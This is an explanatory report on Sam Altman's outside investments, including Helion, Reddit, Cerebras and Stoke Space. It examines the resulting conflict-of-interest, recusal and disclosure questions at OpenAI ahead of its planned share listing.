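# Sam Altman's private investments and conflict-of-interest concerns at OpenAI before its planned IPO

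## The April 2026 report and the company it concerned

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. He holds no shares in OpenAI in his own name. His fortune is invested in hundreds of other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI or have tried to. On 16 April 2026 the Wall Street Journal published "Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own", by Berber Jin and Kate Clark, which the Indian business daily Mint republished. Jin and Clark found that when Altman urges OpenAI to make a deal with a company he partly owns, it is hard to tell whose interest the deal would serve.

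OpenAI was then preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, at a valuation of about $850 billion. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a funding round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion. Investors want to know whether the person running a company is working for the shareholders, and OpenAI's unusual ownership makes that harder to judge than at other companies.

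### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to fund larger-scale research. It finished reorganising its corporate structure on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

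According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the reorganisation produced two linked bodies, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group runs the business, and its shares are the ones the public would buy. It is a public benefit corporation, which, unlike an ordinary company, must pursue its stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote on the day of the reorganisation that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*).

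The Foundation has that control despite owning a minority of the shares. When the reorganisation closed, it held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. By the end of 2025, its shares and rights together were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes.

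The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate power to appoint every member of its board and replace any of them at any time. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, trace this power to a special class of stock called Class N. They belong to a coalition critical of the reorganisation, and they point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Its power to dismiss directors is a little weaker. According to the interpretation in Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the nonprofit's board has the sole right to hire the company's directors but shares the right to fire them.

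On paper, a charity oversees the business and Altman, but at the reorganisation the two had almost the same directors. The Foundation's board had eight members: Taylor and six other directors whom OpenAI describes as independent, plus Altman. All of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee and attends the company's board without a vote. OpenAI promised to move a second director to the Foundation alone within a year. A question about Altman's investments therefore goes to much the same small group, all of them his colleagues, whether it is treated as a matter for the charity or for the company.

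If OpenAI Group overpaid by $100 million for something, about $26 million of the loss would fall on the charity, $27 million on Microsoft and $47 million on employees and other investors, based on their shareholdings in October 2025. Altman would bear none of the loss directly because he is not a direct shareholder.

Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, apart from a brief dismissal in November 2023, and the company has paid him very little for the job. His salary was $66,000 in 2024. In 2023 it was $76,001, while Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, earned $322,201 (Fortune, 2024). These figures are public because American nonprofits must file a yearly return with the tax authorities. The 2024 return, which Altman signed as director, president and chief executive, lists officers' pay but not their private shareholdings.

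Altman's lack of OpenAI shares goes back to the company's origins as a nonprofit. Fortune's 2024 article mentioned talks about giving him a stake if OpenAI became a for-profit business, but he reportedly took none when it reorganised, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Listed companies, by contrast, usually restrict what their top executives may own elsewhere and pay them largely in the company's own shares, so that they gain when other shareholders do.

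### Conflict of interest, self-dealing and recusal

Suppose the head of a school has to hire a bus company, and she owns a third of one of the bidders. She has a conflict of interest because she is deciding on the school's behalf and also stands to gain or lose personally from the decision. The conflict exists before she chooses a bidder. It would remain even if her own firm were the cheapest and safest in town, in which case the school might do well to hire it.

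If she gives her firm the contract at twice the going rate, she goes further and engages in self-dealing, which means using her position to benefit herself at the organisation's expense. The usual protection is recusal, where she steps out of the decision because of her personal interest and the school's governors choose without her.

Having a conflict of interest is not proof of misconduct. If a school does business with a firm that its head partly owns, proving misconduct would take further evidence, such as that the school got a worse deal than it could have had, or that the head concealed her share from the governors. Busy people with money have conflicts all the time. An outsider can reasonably ask whether the right people knew about them and whether somebody else made the decision.

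In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, a start-up trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman is one of Helion's largest investors. When Musk's lawyer asked what the recusal covered, Altman answered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", as GeekWire reported from the courtroom audio. Under that definition, an executive can propose a deal with his own company, argue for it and have a subordinate evaluate it, and still count as recused.

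### What was new in the article

The most important new reporting concerned Helion. Jin and Clark wrote that Altman had recently asked OpenAI to lead Helion's next funding round, when Helion had fallen behind on its technical promises and was running short of cash. According to the fullest summary of the episode, Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million at a price valuing Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. He stayed out of the formal decision. Staff who reviewed the proposal doubted the technology, and some avoided the internal chat channel for discussing it because they feared their messages might later become evidence in court. OpenAI declined to invest but signed an agreement giving it the right to buy electricity from Helion in future.

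The chat channel is evidence that employees thought the proposal looked bad, since they expected a lawsuit over it. It is weaker evidence about whether the proposal was bad for OpenAI, because people can be nervous about a sound deal if their boss stands to profit from it.

The article's other disclosure concerned Stoke Space, a rocket maker that competes with Musk's SpaceX. Altman had approached Stoke in the summer of 2025 about a tie-up with OpenAI. Goel's *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?* had summarised the Journal's earlier reporting on the approach in December 2025. Jin and Clark added that Stoke's shareholders included Hydrazine, Altman's venture-capital firm, which now also serves as his family office (a private company that manages a rich family's money). Business Today attributes the investment to Altman's husband, acting through Hydrazine, and GeekWire attributes it to Altman. The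 discrepancy makes little difference to the conflict, since the same household would gain. But the disclosure changes how the December story reads, because Altman's family owned part of the company he had been courting.

Accounts of the article differ on how much OpenAI's directors knew about this. According to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026), some directors were unaware of the talks with Stoke, and discussions about rocket launches continued into 2026. Business Today reports that people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. Directors who were unaware of the early talks might still have known about Hydrazine's shareholding, which the board could have had on file.

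Another claim is that while SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to invest in Helion as well, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, personally handled the resulting deal. The concern is that an investor eager for a place in OpenAI might do its chief executive a favour, in which case Altman would have benefited from OpenAI's bargaining strength and the company would not. OpenAI's own cash was not at risk. The published accounts don't establish that SoftBank invested in Helion for this reason, and it may have done so because it liked the company.

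### What readers of the Journal already knew

Much of the rest repeated earlier work. In June 2024 the Journal had published an investigation of Altman's holdings, which survives in a repost on nhac.vn, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*. It valued the holdings at no less than $2.8 billion in early 2024, spread over more than 400 companies by Altman's estimate, and described how he borrowed from JPMorgan Chase to invest more. Quartz's summary of the investigation already noted possible conflicts between these investments and OpenAI's deals.

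The passages on the events of 2023 were also familiar. The directors who dismissed Altman that November had said he was not "consistently candid" with them, and the Journal had previously reported that some of them felt unable to judge how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. After his return, a new board under Taylor announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an audit committee of directors to oversee the accounts and review directors' and officers' conflicts. The board never published the details of the policy.

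By 2024, the size of Altman's portfolio was public, as was the general worry that it might create conflicts of interest. The 2026 article went further by naming a company and reporting a specific sum that Altman had asked OpenAI to pay.

### How far the sourcing carries

Most of what the article attributes to named people or public documents is uncontroversial. This includes Altman's salary, his remark to a 2023 Senate hearing that he does the job "because I love it", his admission on a podcast that he was "zero percent" excited about running a listed company, and a statement from Taylor calling him "uniquely qualified". The Journal relied on unnamed people for the contested parts, including the request to OpenAI, the staff's reaction, the Hydrazine stake in Stoke, and the claim that some shareholders had privately wondered whether Taylor should replace Altman before the listing. Jin and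 Clark cited a single person familiar with the discussions as their source for the approach to SoftBank.

Anonymity is normal in this kind of reporting because employees who talk to reporters about their chief executive can lose their jobs. But it also keeps readers from weighing the sources' motives, and someone who wants Altman removed has an obvious reason to talk.

Later events allow a partial check of the Journal's report. In court on 12 May, Altman confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion. He described a 2024 agreement under which OpenAI might one day buy Helion's power, and said he knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but not its details. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from "a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI", acknowledging that a deal was possible. The Journal's sources were right about the lead investor in Helion's funding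 round and close on the valuation, but their figure for the amount was far too low. Jin and Clark had reported that, without OpenAI, Helion was looking for $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, with the investment firm Thrive Capital expected to lead. Seven weeks later Helion announced a $465 million round at a valuation of $15.5 billion, led by Thrive (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*).

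People who knew that much about Helion's fundraising probably also knew about the earlier request to OpenAI. Still, the $500 million figure, the $35 billion valuation and the account of the staff's unease all depend on their word.

Later accounts also exaggerated the claims. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026), an investigative committee of the US Congress, wrote to Altman asking for a briefing and for records on OpenAI's handling of conflicts. The letter quoted the article at length, but paraphrased it as saying that the 2023 board asked Altman to step down "due to" how little its members knew about his investments. Jin and Clark had written only that potential conflicts contributed to the dismissal and that some directors felt in the dark. Wallstreetcn gives Helion's previous valuation as $540 million instead of $5.4 billion, which would make the proposed price about 65 times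 the old valuation rather than six.

### What Jin and Clark did not allege

Jin and Clark did not accuse Altman of breaking the law or of self-dealing. OpenAI ended up buying no shares in either of their two main cases, since it turned Helion down and did not acquire Stoke. They reported that Altman was not part of the formal decision on Helion. His stake in Helion was not a secret, since he had been a shareholder since 2014 and chairman since 2015, and had invested $375 million in 2021. They could not show that he had broken OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, because nobody outside the company knows what the policy requires.

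Why OpenAI turned Helion down is also unclear. The safeguards may have worked, with directors who had no stake rejecting the proposal on its merits. Or the price may have been so high and the technology so unproven that no safeguard was necessary. The answer matters because the next proposal may be a closer call.

The difficulty that Jin and Clark identified would remain even if every fact were known. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time there goes into securing energy and computing power. He could press OpenAI to invest in a fusion company he had already backed because he sincerely believes fusion will supply cheap power, or make exactly the same proposal to rescue a struggling investment with OpenAI's money. The timing, the price and OpenAI managers' instructions to staff to concentrate on the core business give some reason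 for suspicion, but they do not reveal a motive. The argument has therefore moved from what Altman intended to what OpenAI should permit.

Critics say Altman's investments harm OpenAI and its shareholders by drawing the company's money, attention and bargaining power towards businesses he owns. OpenAI's position is that the proper way to handle conflicts is to keep the board informed and have the chief executive recuse himself, and that the company can then deal with a useful supplier even if he owns part of it. Others blame how OpenAI pays him, since a chief executive with a $66,000 salary and no shares in the company is bound to have his fortune elsewhere.

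## What Altman owns and which of those companies deal with OpenAI

Altman made his money by buying small stakes in other people's companies early. In 2005 he joined the first group of founders at Y Combinator, a Californian programme that gives start-ups a small amount of money and extensive advice in return for shares. His own start-up, a location-sharing service called Loopt, sold for little more than it had raised, according to *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024).

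Altman gained far more from Y Combinator than from Loopt. He had been in its first group with the founders of Reddit, the discussion site, and in 2014 he became the programme's president. The job let him find young companies when their shares were cheapest. He bought into several that became famous, including the grocery-delivery company Instacart. He left in 2019 to run OpenAI and kept investing.

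Some of the money he invests belongs to other people. He and his brother Jack set up Hydrazine in 2012, and its backers have included the technology investor Peter Thiel, according to The Information's *Sam Altman’s Tangle of Investments* (2023). He also launched Apollo Projects, a fund for long-shot technologies, with Jack and another brother, Max.

The largest known outside investor in Altman's funds is the University of Michigan. Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, obtained a list of the university endowment's venture investments through a public-records request. The endowment had put $105 million into Hydrazine's second fund, $75 million into its fourth and $18.7 million into Apollo Projects. The two Hydrazine investments were among the largest it had ever made in a venture fund. Altman launched the fourth fund in March 2023, a few months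 after ChatGPT came out, and Michigan was its only outside investor.

Anyone who manages other people's money has a duty to look after it. When OpenAI considers a deal with a company in one of these funds, Altman may therefore have obligations both to OpenAI as its chief executive and to Michigan as its fund manager. Michigan has also invested in OpenAI, so it would have an interest in both sides of the deal. Altman has only a partial interest in any stake Hydrazine holds, because part of any profit goes to outside investors. The split is not public.

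In 2023 an OpenAI spokeswoman told Mathews that Altman spent "only a small fraction of his time investing" and kept the board informed. Altman had said that summer that he avoided investments that were directly an issue for the company he ran, and that his approach was to "disclose everything". Avoiding such investments has become harder as OpenAI has grown, because it needs chips, electricity and data centres, takes an interest in medicine and even rockets, and so could have reason to deal with almost any technology company Altman owns.

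### Borrowing against start-up shares

Altman has also invested borrowed money. The Journal's 2024 investigation, as reposted on nhac.vn, describes a line of credit from JPMorgan Chase, his longtime personal bank, that let him put hundreds of millions of dollars more into private companies. According to Business Today, he pledged shares in start-ups as collateral.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that he owns start-up shares worth $100 million. He pledges them to the bank, borrows $40 million and buys shares in more start-ups. He now has $140 million of shares and a debt of $40 million. If all the shares double in value to $280 million, he has $240 million after the debt, ignoring interest, compared with $200 million without the loan. If they halve to $70 million, he has $30 million after the debt, compared with $50 million without the loan.

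A fall in prices can leave him short of collateral long before he wants to sell anything. Banks usually cap a loan at some fraction of what the collateral is worth. If the cap is half and prices halve, the shares he pledged are worth $50 million and support a loan of only $25 million, but he owes $40 million. He has to repay $15 million or pledge something else. Even if he pledges all the shares he bought with the loan, he is $5 million short.

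Start-up shares are hard to sell at such a moment, because they have no public market and the company may have to approve a sale. Altman would probably sell whatever he could sell fastest, and the bank could claim the pledged shares if that did not raise enough. The Journal called the strategy rare among venture capitalists, since so many young companies fail. Altman's current debt, the bank's terms and the list of pledged shares are not public, and no published account of the loan describes the bank demanding more collateral.

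The loan matters for OpenAI because its deals could change the value of the shares Altman has pledged. Shares in a start-up get a new price when somebody invests, rather than every few seconds as listed shares do, and the investor who leads the funding round has a large part in setting it. If OpenAI invested in a company whose shares Altman had pledged, or signed a big contract with it, the shares would probably rise in value and he could borrow more against them. If the company were about to raise money at a lower price, the same contract might spare him a demand from the bank. The debt therefore gives him a reason to care about current valuations, even in companies whose shares he means to keep for decades.

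### Four estimates of his holdings

Nobody has published a complete list of Altman's investments, and the published totals measure different things.

In March 2024, Massa and Galpotthawela valued Altman's fortune at at least $2 billion for the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. Using regulatory filings and Bloomberg's own estimates, they found $1.2 billion in Hydrazine funds and $434 million in Apollo Projects. The true figure was probably higher, because they left out companies that do not disclose his stake, such as Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink.

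The Journal's estimate of $2.8 billion, published three months later, was also a minimum. It used company filings and the paper's own enquiries to value the holdings Altman controlled in early 2024, which may include some money that belongs to Hydrazine's outside investors. The count of more than 400 companies is less reliable, because it comes from Altman himself and he may no longer own shares in all of them.

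Musk's lawsuit produced better evidence. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with the fair market value of Altman's stake in each on 31 December 2025. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The four values Reuters published add up to almost $2.6 billion, about two-thirds of it in Helion.

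Forbes, which Reuters also cites, put Altman's whole fortune at $4 billion. If both figures are roughly right, nearly two-thirds of his wealth was in companies that had dealt with OpenAI. Without Helion, the proportion falls to less than a quarter. These proportions are rough because Forbes's valuations of the same companies may differ from those in the court list.

In June 2026 the Journal identified more than 80 companies in which Altman had invested. At least ten of them had reached a deal with OpenAI or were discussing one. These numbers come from 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile summary by a Chinese technology outlet whose headline describes OpenAI as Altman's private cash machine. The count of at least ten is still plausible, since the nine companies on the court list and Stoke Space already make ten.

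Altman estimated that he and his funds had made 400 investments, while the Journal counted the 80 it could identify. The difference does not mean that he sold most of his portfolio. By either count, companies that deal with OpenAI are a small minority of his investments, though they may account for most of his fortune.

### The companies on the court list

The table covers the nine companies on the court list, plus Stoke Space and a chip start-up called Rain AI, with which OpenAI also had dealings. "Unknown" means the reporting on the trial and the companies does not settle the point. Stakes are as of 31 December 2025 unless the table gives another date.

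| Company | Altman's stake | Dealing with OpenAI | His part in it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (nuclear fusion) | $1.7 billion, about a third of the company | Agreements on future electricity in 2024 and March 2026; a proposed investment | Asked the board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and vouched for it; says he recused himself from the 2024 deal; reportedly proposed the investment | OpenAI has received no power so far and declined to invest |
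| Stripe (payments software) | $633 million | A business deal, terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing medicine) | $258 million | A partnership, terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reddit (discussion site) | None; $754 million in May 2024 | Content deal of May 2024, worth $200 million | Took part in the negotiations; says the board was to approve the final terms | Deal signed; he had sold his shares by the end of 2025 |
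| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million; about $27.6 million in May 2026 | Computing deal worth more than $20 billion, with a $1 billion loan from OpenAI | Unknown | Deal signed; Cerebras listed its shares in May 2026 |
| Lattice (personnel software), Humane (AI devices), Software Applications (AI software), Formation Bio (AI-assisted drug development) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stoke Space (rockets; not on the court list) | Unknown, through Hydrazine | Talks about a tie-up from summer 2025 | Made the approach himself | No deal |
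| Rain AI (AI chips; not on the court list) | Unknown; first invested in 2018 | Non-binding plan of 2019 to buy $51 million of chips | Unknown | OpenAI bought no chips, but later bought some patents |

Stripe is Altman's second-largest holding on the list and probably one of the less worrying. It was worth $65 billion in 2024, according to Quartz, so one customer would have to bring it an enormous amount of business to change its value much. OpenAI could affect the value of a company like Retro much more. Altman invested $180 million in Retro, and his stake was worth $258 million at the end of 2025. 新智元 attributes a rise in Retro's valuation to the prestige of working with OpenAI, but gives no evidence.

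Altman's brother Jack co-founded Lattice, so the value of Altman's own shares in the company may understate what his family stood to gain from its dealings with OpenAI.

### Reddit

When Reddit filed to go public in February 2024, entities affiliated with Altman owned 8.7% of it, more than twice the stake of co-founder Steve Huffman. Altman had also run the site briefly in 2014. His conflict of interest was publicly visible when OpenAI agreed in May 2024 to pay to bring Reddit's content into ChatGPT and other products.

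Reddit's shares rose 10% after the announcement. Altman and the entities he controlled then owned 7.6% of the company, and the rise increased the value of their stake by $69 million, to $754 million. OpenAI said in a blog post that Altman had not led the talks.

Altman gave a fuller account in court two years later. GeekWire put the deal at $200 million and reported that he testified it came out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. Reuters quoted him as testifying, "We decided that the board would approve any final terms." He added that other people had been in the room with him, and called the arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict".

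OpenAI's 2024 statement and Altman's testimony can both be true, since a person can take part in talks without leading them. Still, a reader of the statement would probably have assumed that he had stayed out. He and his funds owned shares in the other company worth roughly $685 million just before the announcement, and most people would hesitate to call it recusal when an executive with such a stake takes part in the negotiations.

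Board approval of the final terms protects OpenAI from a plainly bad contract, but it is less likely to catch one that is merely worse than it could have been. Suppose Reddit would have accepted $170 million and the negotiators agreed on $200 million. The directors would see the $200 million contract and the arguments for it, but they couldn't know that $170 million was possible, because only the negotiators could have found that out.

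No evidence has emerged that anything like this happened, and the board had a sensible reason to want Altman there. He had known Reddit's founders for almost twenty years, and a lawsuit might have cost OpenAI more than the deal did. The board could have got much of the same benefit if he had briefed the negotiators beforehand and then left. We don't know whether the directors considered that.

The $69 million was a gain on paper, some of it may have belonged to other investors in Altman's funds, and share prices move for many reasons. Still, it was far more than his side's share of OpenAI's payment, which was about $15 million (7.6% of $200 million). Investors presumably took the deal as a sign that Reddit's archive was worth more than they had thought. This suggests that Altman stood to gain much more from the deal happening than from OpenAI paying a high price. A director worried about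 the conflict should therefore have asked whether OpenAI needed Reddit's content as well as whether the price was fair.

### Cerebras

Molo also questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras. Altman's stake in the company was worth $3.2 million according to the court list, but the figures for both the deal and the stake were already out of date.

Cerebras makes chips the size of dinner plates, designed to run finished AI models very quickly. Altman first invested in it in 2017, according to *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* (Fahrutdinov, 2026). OpenAI once considered buying the company, according to legal filings by Musk's lawyers cited in TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO*. The lawyers claim Musk did not know that OpenAI's executives had personally invested in Cerebras. OpenAI never bought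 the company, but in December 2025 it agreed to become one of its largest customers.

When OpenAI and Cerebras announced the agreement in January, unnamed people put its size at more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). In its listing prospectus, Cerebras (2026) put it at more than $20 billion. Both figures are for the same 750 megawatts of computing capacity, and the earlier one may have been a cautious minimum. OpenAI has the option to buy more capacity, up to a total of two gigawatts.

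The OpenAI contract is worth about forty times Cerebras' 2025 revenue of $510 million. When Cerebras first tried to go public, investors worried that it depended too heavily on customers in Abu Dhabi. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) describes the contracts with OpenAI and Amazon as an apparent answer to that worry.

Investors paid $36.23 a share for Cerebras in September 2025 and $89.02 in January 2026, the month of the announcement. In May the company went public at $185 a share, and the stock rose about 68% on the first day of trading, which valued Cerebras at roughly $67 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year's Largest IPO* (2026).

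Altman owned 89,373 shares. At $36.23 each, they come to $3.2 million, the figure on the court list. So the list apparently used a price set three months before OpenAI signed the contract, even though the valuation date was a week after the signing. At the January price, his shares were worth about $8 million. They were worth $16 million at the listing price, according to The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, and about $27.6 million at the end of the first day, according to Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* (2026).

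That is a gain of about $24 million in less than five months, which is about 370 times Altman's 2024 salary from OpenAI but less than 1% of his fortune. OpenAI's contract can't explain all of the gain, since Cerebras also signed up Amazon in March and investors were keen on AI chips generally, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

OpenAI did far better out of Cerebras's rise than Altman did. In January it lent Cerebras $1 billion, and as part of the agreement it received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers 33.4 million shares at a thousandth of a cent each, or about $334 for the lot. OpenAI earns the shares in stages:

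- It earned about 13% of them by making the loan.
- It earns another 17% once Cerebras's market value, averaged over 30 days, exceeds $40 billion, or once OpenAI has made certain payments.
- It earns the remaining 70% as Cerebras delivers computing capacity, and gets all of them only if it buys the full two gigawatts.

The Information valued the shares OpenAI was likely to earn soon after the listing at $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times the value of Altman's own stake at the same price. A rise in Cerebras's share price therefore helped OpenAI as well as its chief executive, and the warrant gave OpenAI a share of the increase in value that its own business brought about. The reported terms of the Reddit deal include nothing similar. The warrant doesn't prove that the Cerebras contract was a good one, since OpenAI still has to pay more than $20 billion for the computing power, and the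 shares are in effect a discount on that bill.

Altman's part in the negotiations is unknown. He helped promote the listing by praising Cerebras's chips in a video, though customers often praise their suppliers, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want the listing to go well. The prospectus quoted Altman but did not include him in its table of major shareholders, which covers only directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of the shares. He had about 0.05%.

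### Stoke Space and Rain AI

Altman himself approached the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his fund Hydrazine holds a stake of unknown size. According to GeekWire, the idea was for the company to work with OpenAI on data centres in space. The talks produced no deal, and there is no sign that they raised the value of the shares.

The failed approach still matters because Altman's definition of recusal covers only the final stages of talks. These talks never got that far, so under that definition he never had to step aside. Any directors who were unaware of the talks could not have stepped in earlier either.

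Early talks commit a company to less than a signed contract does, and a chief executive has to be able to explore ideas without calling a board meeting each time. But a rule requiring Altman to disclose his stake before the first conversation would take very little effort to follow, and it would let somebody else decide who should have that conversation. OpenAI's unpublished policy may already contain such a rule.

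OpenAI does not automatically rescue Altman's companies. He invested in the chip start-up Rain AI in 2018, and the next year OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to spend $51 million on its chips once they were available, if a trial succeeded. OpenAI never bought any. The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup* describes how Rain later failed to find a buyer and lost almost all its staff. OpenAI considered buying the company but acquired only some of its patents.

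Even so, the non-binding letter cost OpenAI nothing and may have had some value for Rain's shareholders while it lasted. A start-up with no product could use it to show investors that a well-known customer intended to buy $51 million worth of its future product. It is unclear whether Rain used the letter to raise money.

### Which of these conflicts are serious

The seriousness of a conflict is better judged by how much Altman's side could gain than by the size of the contract. The Cerebras deal is at least a hundred times larger than the Reddit deal, but Altman and his funds had far more at stake in Reddit. If a deal with OpenAI added $1 billion to the other company's value, Altman's side would gain $76 million from the 7.6% stake in Reddit, about $500,000 from his 0.05% of Cerebras, or more than $300 million from a third of Helion.

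A deal with OpenAI could hardly transform Stripe, but it could greatly increase the value of a chip maker like Cerebras, with $510 million in revenue, or a start-up with no revenue. This is partly why Altman's small stake in Cerebras multiplied in value. If he had owned 7.6% of the company instead of 0.05%, his shares would have been worth more than $4 billion after its first day of trading, and the deal would have been the largest conflict of interest on the list.

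These sums measure only how much he might gain, not whether he could affect the decision. On that second question, the Reddit deal looks worse than the Cerebras deal on current evidence, because he is known to have been present for the talks. A large stake does less harm if the executive has no part in choosing the partner, negotiating the terms or picking the people who do. That condition is hard for a chief executive to meet, since almost everyone who might take his place in the talks works for him.

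By this reasoning, Retro deserves more attention than it has had. Altman's stake in it is about eighty times the Cerebras stake attributed to him in the court list, and a partnership with OpenAI could change the value of such a young company. It is not known who proposed that partnership, who negotiated it for OpenAI, or what either side paid.

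## The case that Altman's investments harm OpenAI and its investors

The missing details about Retro are typical, and Altman's critics object to the secrecy as much as to the deals. They include a committee chairman in Congress, ten state attorneys general, a coalition of labour and charitable groups, and Elon Musk. Each has made part of the argument. Pieced together from their letters and court filings, it goes like this:

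1. As chief executive, Altman can steer OpenAI's money and name towards companies he partly owns.
2. A deal with OpenAI raises the value of those companies, so he can gain even if OpenAI does not.
3. Outsiders cannot see everything he owns or the rules meant to restrain him.
4. The charity that owns part of OpenAI, and the people who will one day buy its shares, therefore bear a risk they cannot price.

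Altman's investments could harm OpenAI and its investors even if he is honest. An executive who sincerely overrates a company he has backed for ten years could do the same damage as a dishonest one.

### How OpenAI could lose while Altman gained

As a hypothetical example, suppose a start-up is worth $400 million and Altman owns a quarter of it. OpenAI pays $100 million for new shares at a price that values the company at $1 billion, including the new money. OpenAI now owns 10% of a company that is really worth $500 million (the original $400 million plus OpenAI's cash), so its shares are worth $50 million, half of what it paid. Altman's shares, worth $100 million before the deal, are worth $225 million at the price OpenAI paid.

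Most of that gain is on paper. Once everyone recognised the start-up's true value, he would be only $12.5 million better off. Until then he could borrow against the higher figure, or sell to investors who assumed OpenAI had good reasons for paying so much.

James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has this kind of inflation in mind. He wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 that the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' investments in start-ups serve to "artificially inflate valuations". He also wanted to make sure that nobody diverts money donated to charity. That concern fits OpenAI poorly, because any investment in Helion would presumably have come from the for-profit company, which has raised most of its money from investors.

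Even at a fair price, a contract with one of Altman's companies could harm OpenAI if another supplier would have been better, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts would look wrong. Rival suppliers might not bid if they expected Altman's company to win.

The evidence that Altman has tried to steer deals is stronger than the evidence that he has succeeded, since neither the Helion investment nor the Stoke Space deal went ahead. Reddit is the clearest exception, and the jump in its share price suggests that a deal with OpenAI can raise a company's value.

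Having other people at OpenAI make the final decision does not fully answer this concern, because some of them have invested alongside Altman. Comer's letter cites a Reuters report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed, as well as a percentage of Altman's family fund. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website lists Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, as investors. Of the four, only Sutskever had left OpenAI before it signed the Cerebras contract.

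If Altman recuses himself from a decision and Brockman makes it instead, Brockman may also profit when Altman's investments do well. This is probably the critics' best point, and it doesn't depend on any claim about Altman's character. It would matter less if Brockman's and D'Angelo's stakes were tiny, or if they had recused themselves too. Neither the size of D'Angelo's stake nor his part in approving the Cerebras contract is public.

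### What outsiders cannot see

Comer asked OpenAI for two things by 22 May: a briefing from a senior lawyer or another suitable officer on how the company identifies and prevents conflicts of interest, and all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's past and present conflict policies. The documents would show the rules and perhaps how the audit committee applied them, but Comer did not ask for a list of Altman's investments.

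The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer it. No reply from OpenAI or later step by the committee is public, though OpenAI may have answered privately.

Ten state attorneys general asked for the holdings themselves. On 12 May, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, they wrote to Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that reviews a company's documents before it sells shares to the public. According to Columbia Gorge News, they wanted OpenAI's filings to disclose:

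- all of Altman's investments, direct or indirect, in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future;
- every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's help in financing or doing business with a company he had a stake in, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it;
- the circumstances of his removal in November 2023, including the board's findings about his candour and his failure to disclose investments, and what OpenAI has done about them since;
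- how OpenAI will manage and disclose his conflicts after the listing.

The request for rejected proposals could be the most revealing, because a rejected proposal leaves no contract for an investor to find. The Helion proposal became public only because people talked to the Wall Street Journal.

The attorneys general warned that failing to disclose such matters would expose OpenAI to investigation under securities law, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment, and the SEC has not publicly replied.

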